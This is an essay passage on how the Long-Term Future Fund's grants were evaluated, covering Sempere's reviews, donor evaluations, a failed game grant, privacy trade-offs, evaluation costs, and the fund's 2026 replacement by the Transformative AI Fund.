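Within weeks of publishing his scores, Sempere tried a method that might have shown how much good a project did, not only whether it met its goals. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), he listed the questions someone would have to answer to quantify an organisation's impact, and gave tentative answers based mostly on public documents and conversations with colleagues.

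The method worked best where an organisation had already published numbers. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Its own model gave roughly a 95% chance that extra money for its work would do more good than extra money for AI safety. Sempere put his own estimates into the model and got about 50%. He still thought the case for work in this area was fairly solid. It was harder to judge whether ALLFED did the work well, and the organisation had not answered his questions about its staff numbers and 2020 budget.

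He relied much more on his own taste where there was no model. For the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, he skimmed the researchers' past work and sorted the researchers by whether they shared his priorities. He counted about five who did, four he was unsure about and 14 he considered unaligned or unproductive. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective", and he included their criticism in the text.

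Sempere never reached the numerical estimates he was aiming for. To rank the organisations, he would have had to quantify every remaining uncertainty and convert each organisation's results into a common unit. He warned readers not to use the evaluations for real decisions yet. Readers had another reason for caution, because his earlier comparison of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three of its assessments.

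### A view from inside the fund

Asya Bergal, who became chair of the LTFF in February 2021, had access to the applications, the managers' reasoning and the private grants. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (2023), she guessed that the fund had been "pretty (positively) impactful". It was one of the first funders to make small grants to individuals. Anyone could apply for anything at any time, which she thought let the fund find opportunities that others missed. The grantees she singled out as great included Robert Miles, the prediction-market site Manifold Markets and SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

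She did not say how many grants had failed or what made a grant great, and she used only publicly named grantees as examples. Most of her self-criticism was about slow and unreliable replies to applicants. She said she had no particular reason to think grant quality had declined, but she had helped choose many of the grants, and the managers had little time to review past ones. The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, while managers generally worked three to ten hours a week.

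Rebecca Kagan, another former manager, replied that the managers relied heavily on personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. She had not returned to the fund partly because she was sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Bergal's list of successes leaves out the strangers the fund turned down, so it cannot show that Kagan's criticism is wrong.

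### An evaluation for donors

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, needed to decide whether to rely on the LTFF when advising donors. Its *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund, citing the quality of its applicants among other things. Giving What We Can also gave the LTFF half the budget of its new Risks and Resilience Fund.

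The other half went to the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) compared the two funds and found no clear reason to give the next dollar to one over the other. The team had spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, including planning and correspondence, and admitted it had limited expertise in the field. Giving What We Can and EA Funds also belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

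The team originally planned to ask whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities. External reviewers objected that nobody could meet that standard if it was taken literally, so the team asked instead whether donors had a clearly better option. That question is sensible for someone who has to give the money somewhere, but a fund can pass the test because its rivals are no better or because nobody has examined them yet. Passing is therefore little evidence of how many of the fund's past grants worked.

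### The video game that did not appear

*Review of Past Grants* (2024) returned to online searches to look for the results of a July 2022 grant. The LTFF had approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer found no mention of the game outside the fund's own records. The company had abandoned its one earlier release, a city-building simulator.

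Habryka, the main evaluator of the grant, agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He added that most early-stage ventures produce nothing, and the fund had made this grant when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find. The fund's team believed the developer had put in the promised hours. If so, this was an honest attempt that failed, but someone searching online couldn't tell whether the grantee had tried and failed or had taken the money and done nothing.

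The reviewer claimed to have found "numerous other cases, many even worse", but did not list them. Several commenters thought the example was cherry-picked, and one asked for a sample selected to favour neither side. The same commenter still saw a possible problem with the fund's vetting, arguing that a grant can reasonably gamble on whether a video or game becomes popular, but not on whether it gets made. The distinction is reasonable, but one case is not enough to tell how often the fund paid for things that never appeared. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, asked to see the reviewer's other cases so he could check them against the fund's internal progress reports.

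Even a finished game can be hard to assess. A game in which an AI makes paperclips had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days, but commenters disagreed about its value. One knew of nobody who had gone into technical AI safety because of it. Another knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it, and guessed that it would have been worth at least $100,000 to the fund.

The reviewer had also assumed that donors expected analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's. Habryka begged donors not to expect this, saying of work on the long-term future, "Such analysis does not exist." He said people who wanted that rigour should stick to global health charities. Another manager said the average LTFF grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's average was more than $5 million.

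The difference in size is a good reason to do less analysis before each grant, but a fund should still check its results as a whole. Parikh agreed that the LTFF should publish more retrospective evaluations. He said it had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results, and he suspected that finding a better solution should be a priority for the next six months. One participant had searched in 2022 and found no published assessments of EA Funds' grants, and was almost certain that nobody had evaluated any since. Another participant then pointed them to Sempere's review.

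### Whose results to publish

The 2024 reviewer chose a company as the example because most of the other recipients were individuals. Sempere had faced the same problem with a whole list of grantees. In *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community*, he described five options:

1. Publish every evaluation, including the negative ones.
2. Publish the totals and all but the most embarrassing evaluations.
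3. Publish the totals and only the positive evaluations.
4. Publish the totals and two evaluations, one of a person whose permission he had asked and one of a fairly public figure.
5. Publish only the totals.

He chose the fourth because it seemed the least risky. The fifth would have exposed nobody, but it would have given readers no example of his reasoning. He thought most grantees had taken worthwhile risks in good faith, and that a negative review might make them feel worse or lead other people to treat them badly. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake would hurt the person it concerned far more than anyone else. He did later find errors in the review.

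The second and third options would have given less protection than they seem to, because the fund had already published its list of grantees. Readers could have seen whose evaluations were missing and assumed they were negative.

The case for publishing more is that readers learn more from individual evaluations than from totals, and can point out errors that totals would hide. Sempere also wondered whether evaluators should let people respond before publication, which might produce a more accurate picture but would add a lot of work. He thought it was generally acceptable to evaluate public figures and organisations publicly. An evaluator could therefore name organisations and report only totals for private individuals, but few of the recommendations in the two rounds he examined were for organisations.

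The LTFF later made outside evaluation harder by letting grantees opt out of public reporting. Bergal defended the change because she thought it had brought in better grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that 52 grantees opted out between January 2022 and April 2023. Their grants totaled $1.41 million, or 11% of the money the managers had recommended. Zhang (2024), in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, counted another 13, who had received $529,819. Parikh regretted that the fund's most notable advocacy grants were private. An evaluator who used only public sources would therefore miss some successes as well as some failures.

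### What evaluation would cost

In 2021, EA Funds' director suggested paying $2,000 for reviews that readers received well. For a review the size of Sempere's, that would be about 0.25% of the money under review. Such a prize is cheap for the funder, but reviewers have to do the work before knowing whether they will be paid. It also rewards what readers like, and readers who cannot see the individual ratings cannot easily judge their accuracy.

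In 2024, Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the original review, said it would probably be reasonable to spend 2% to 8% of the LTFF's budget on evaluation, but warned that funders often showed little interest in paying for it. Another commenter suggested giving 2% to an external evaluator. A fund that spent $1 million a year would set aside $60,000 over three years, which the commenter thought would pay a very competent person for four to six months.

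The LTFF had grown well beyond that size. In the 16 months to April 2023, it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. At the commenter's rate of pay, the proposed shares would have bought the following:

| Share spent on evaluation | Total | Per grant | Working days per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $243,000 | $740 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 8% | $973,000 | $2,980 | 4 to 6 |

With even a day per grant, an evaluator could write to the grantee and read some of the work. Evaluating a random sample would allow more depth and address the complaint about cherry-picking. If the evaluator spent the 2% on 50 grants, they could give each one seven to ten days and estimate the fund's success rate to within about 13 percentage points either way.

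A random sample is a poor way to look for rare, very large successes. If only five of the 327 grants were exceptional, the sample would have a 43% chance of containing none of them. An evaluator would also need to examine every grant that the managers or others considered possibly exceptional, and report those separately from the sample.

Incentives limit public evaluation as much as money does. Donors and other funders would get much of the benefit, while the fund would bear the cost and any embarrassment. Bergal described a choice between helping the wider community learn and making more good grants, and she preferred the second. She stopped requiring detailed public reports when the managers became overwhelmed with applications.

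### Using what grantees already report

In 2021, EA Funds' director also proposed reusing grantees' own reports. This would give an evaluator access to work that a search cannot find, without asking grantees to write anything new. By 2024, LTFF grantees were submitting progress reports every six months. The fund could therefore learn about grantees who never applied again, whom Habryka's 2019 plan to review grants on reapplication would have missed.

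However, the fund used these reports when it considered further grants to the same people, so grantees who wanted more money had a reason to describe their last project favourably. In 2024, one commenter suggested emailing grantees a form that showed their original application and asked how well they had met their goals, then checking a random selection of the answers to encourage honesty.

Another commenter doubted that any incentives would be strong enough to make self-assessments trustworthy, though they might be better than nothing, and preferred reviews by outsiders, even very brief ones that recorded only whether there was evidence that a project had happened. The fund's team said that grantees who felt they had underperformed often got in touch to return money or change their plans. This suggests that many grantees are honest about failure, but it doesn't show how many others kept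 quiet. Random checks by an outsider, who could publish the totals without naming anyone, would help to estimate that number.

### The Transformative AI Fund

In August 2026, the LTFF's managers closed the fund, and EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund as its successor, with a new full-time team. By then the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Sempere scored 23 of them, about 3% of the grants and 2% of the money.

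*Closing the LTFF* (2026) attributes the decision partly to the managers' wish to spend their time on other work and partly to the legal difficulty of making unusual grants within a larger charity. The new fund has a different name because the LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and the new team had yet to earn a reputation. Readers made much the same point about Sempere's results in 2021. The announcement does not mention a final review of the LTFF's grants.

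The managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that has since decided its first round of grants. Donors on the platform choose which evaluators to rely on, so they could directly use evidence of how those evaluators' earlier choices turned out.

EA Funds promised regular reports on the new fund, quarterly at first, that would break down grants by cause area, size and "impact assessment" and explain some representative grants. It expected to publish the first before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge the fund by these reports once they appeared. It did not explicitly promise to evaluate grants after grantees had spent the money, and "impact assessment" could mean only the team's estimates when it makes each grant. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, a page for donors, adds that the team tracks the outcomes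 of applications. The team may therefore collect the information needed for a retrospective evaluation, but it has not clearly committed to publishing one.

Other funders share less with the public. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund that supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. The fund offers its first disbursement report to people considering donating more than $100,000.

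According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), EA Funds has agreed to an outside evaluation of the new fund once it has a track record. The evaluation should begin in early 2027. Giving What We Can will not rely on its 2023 evaluation of the LTFF, because the team and scope have changed. It had wanted to complete evaluations of several funders in this field in 2026, but only one of the eight it approached, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was available and ready.
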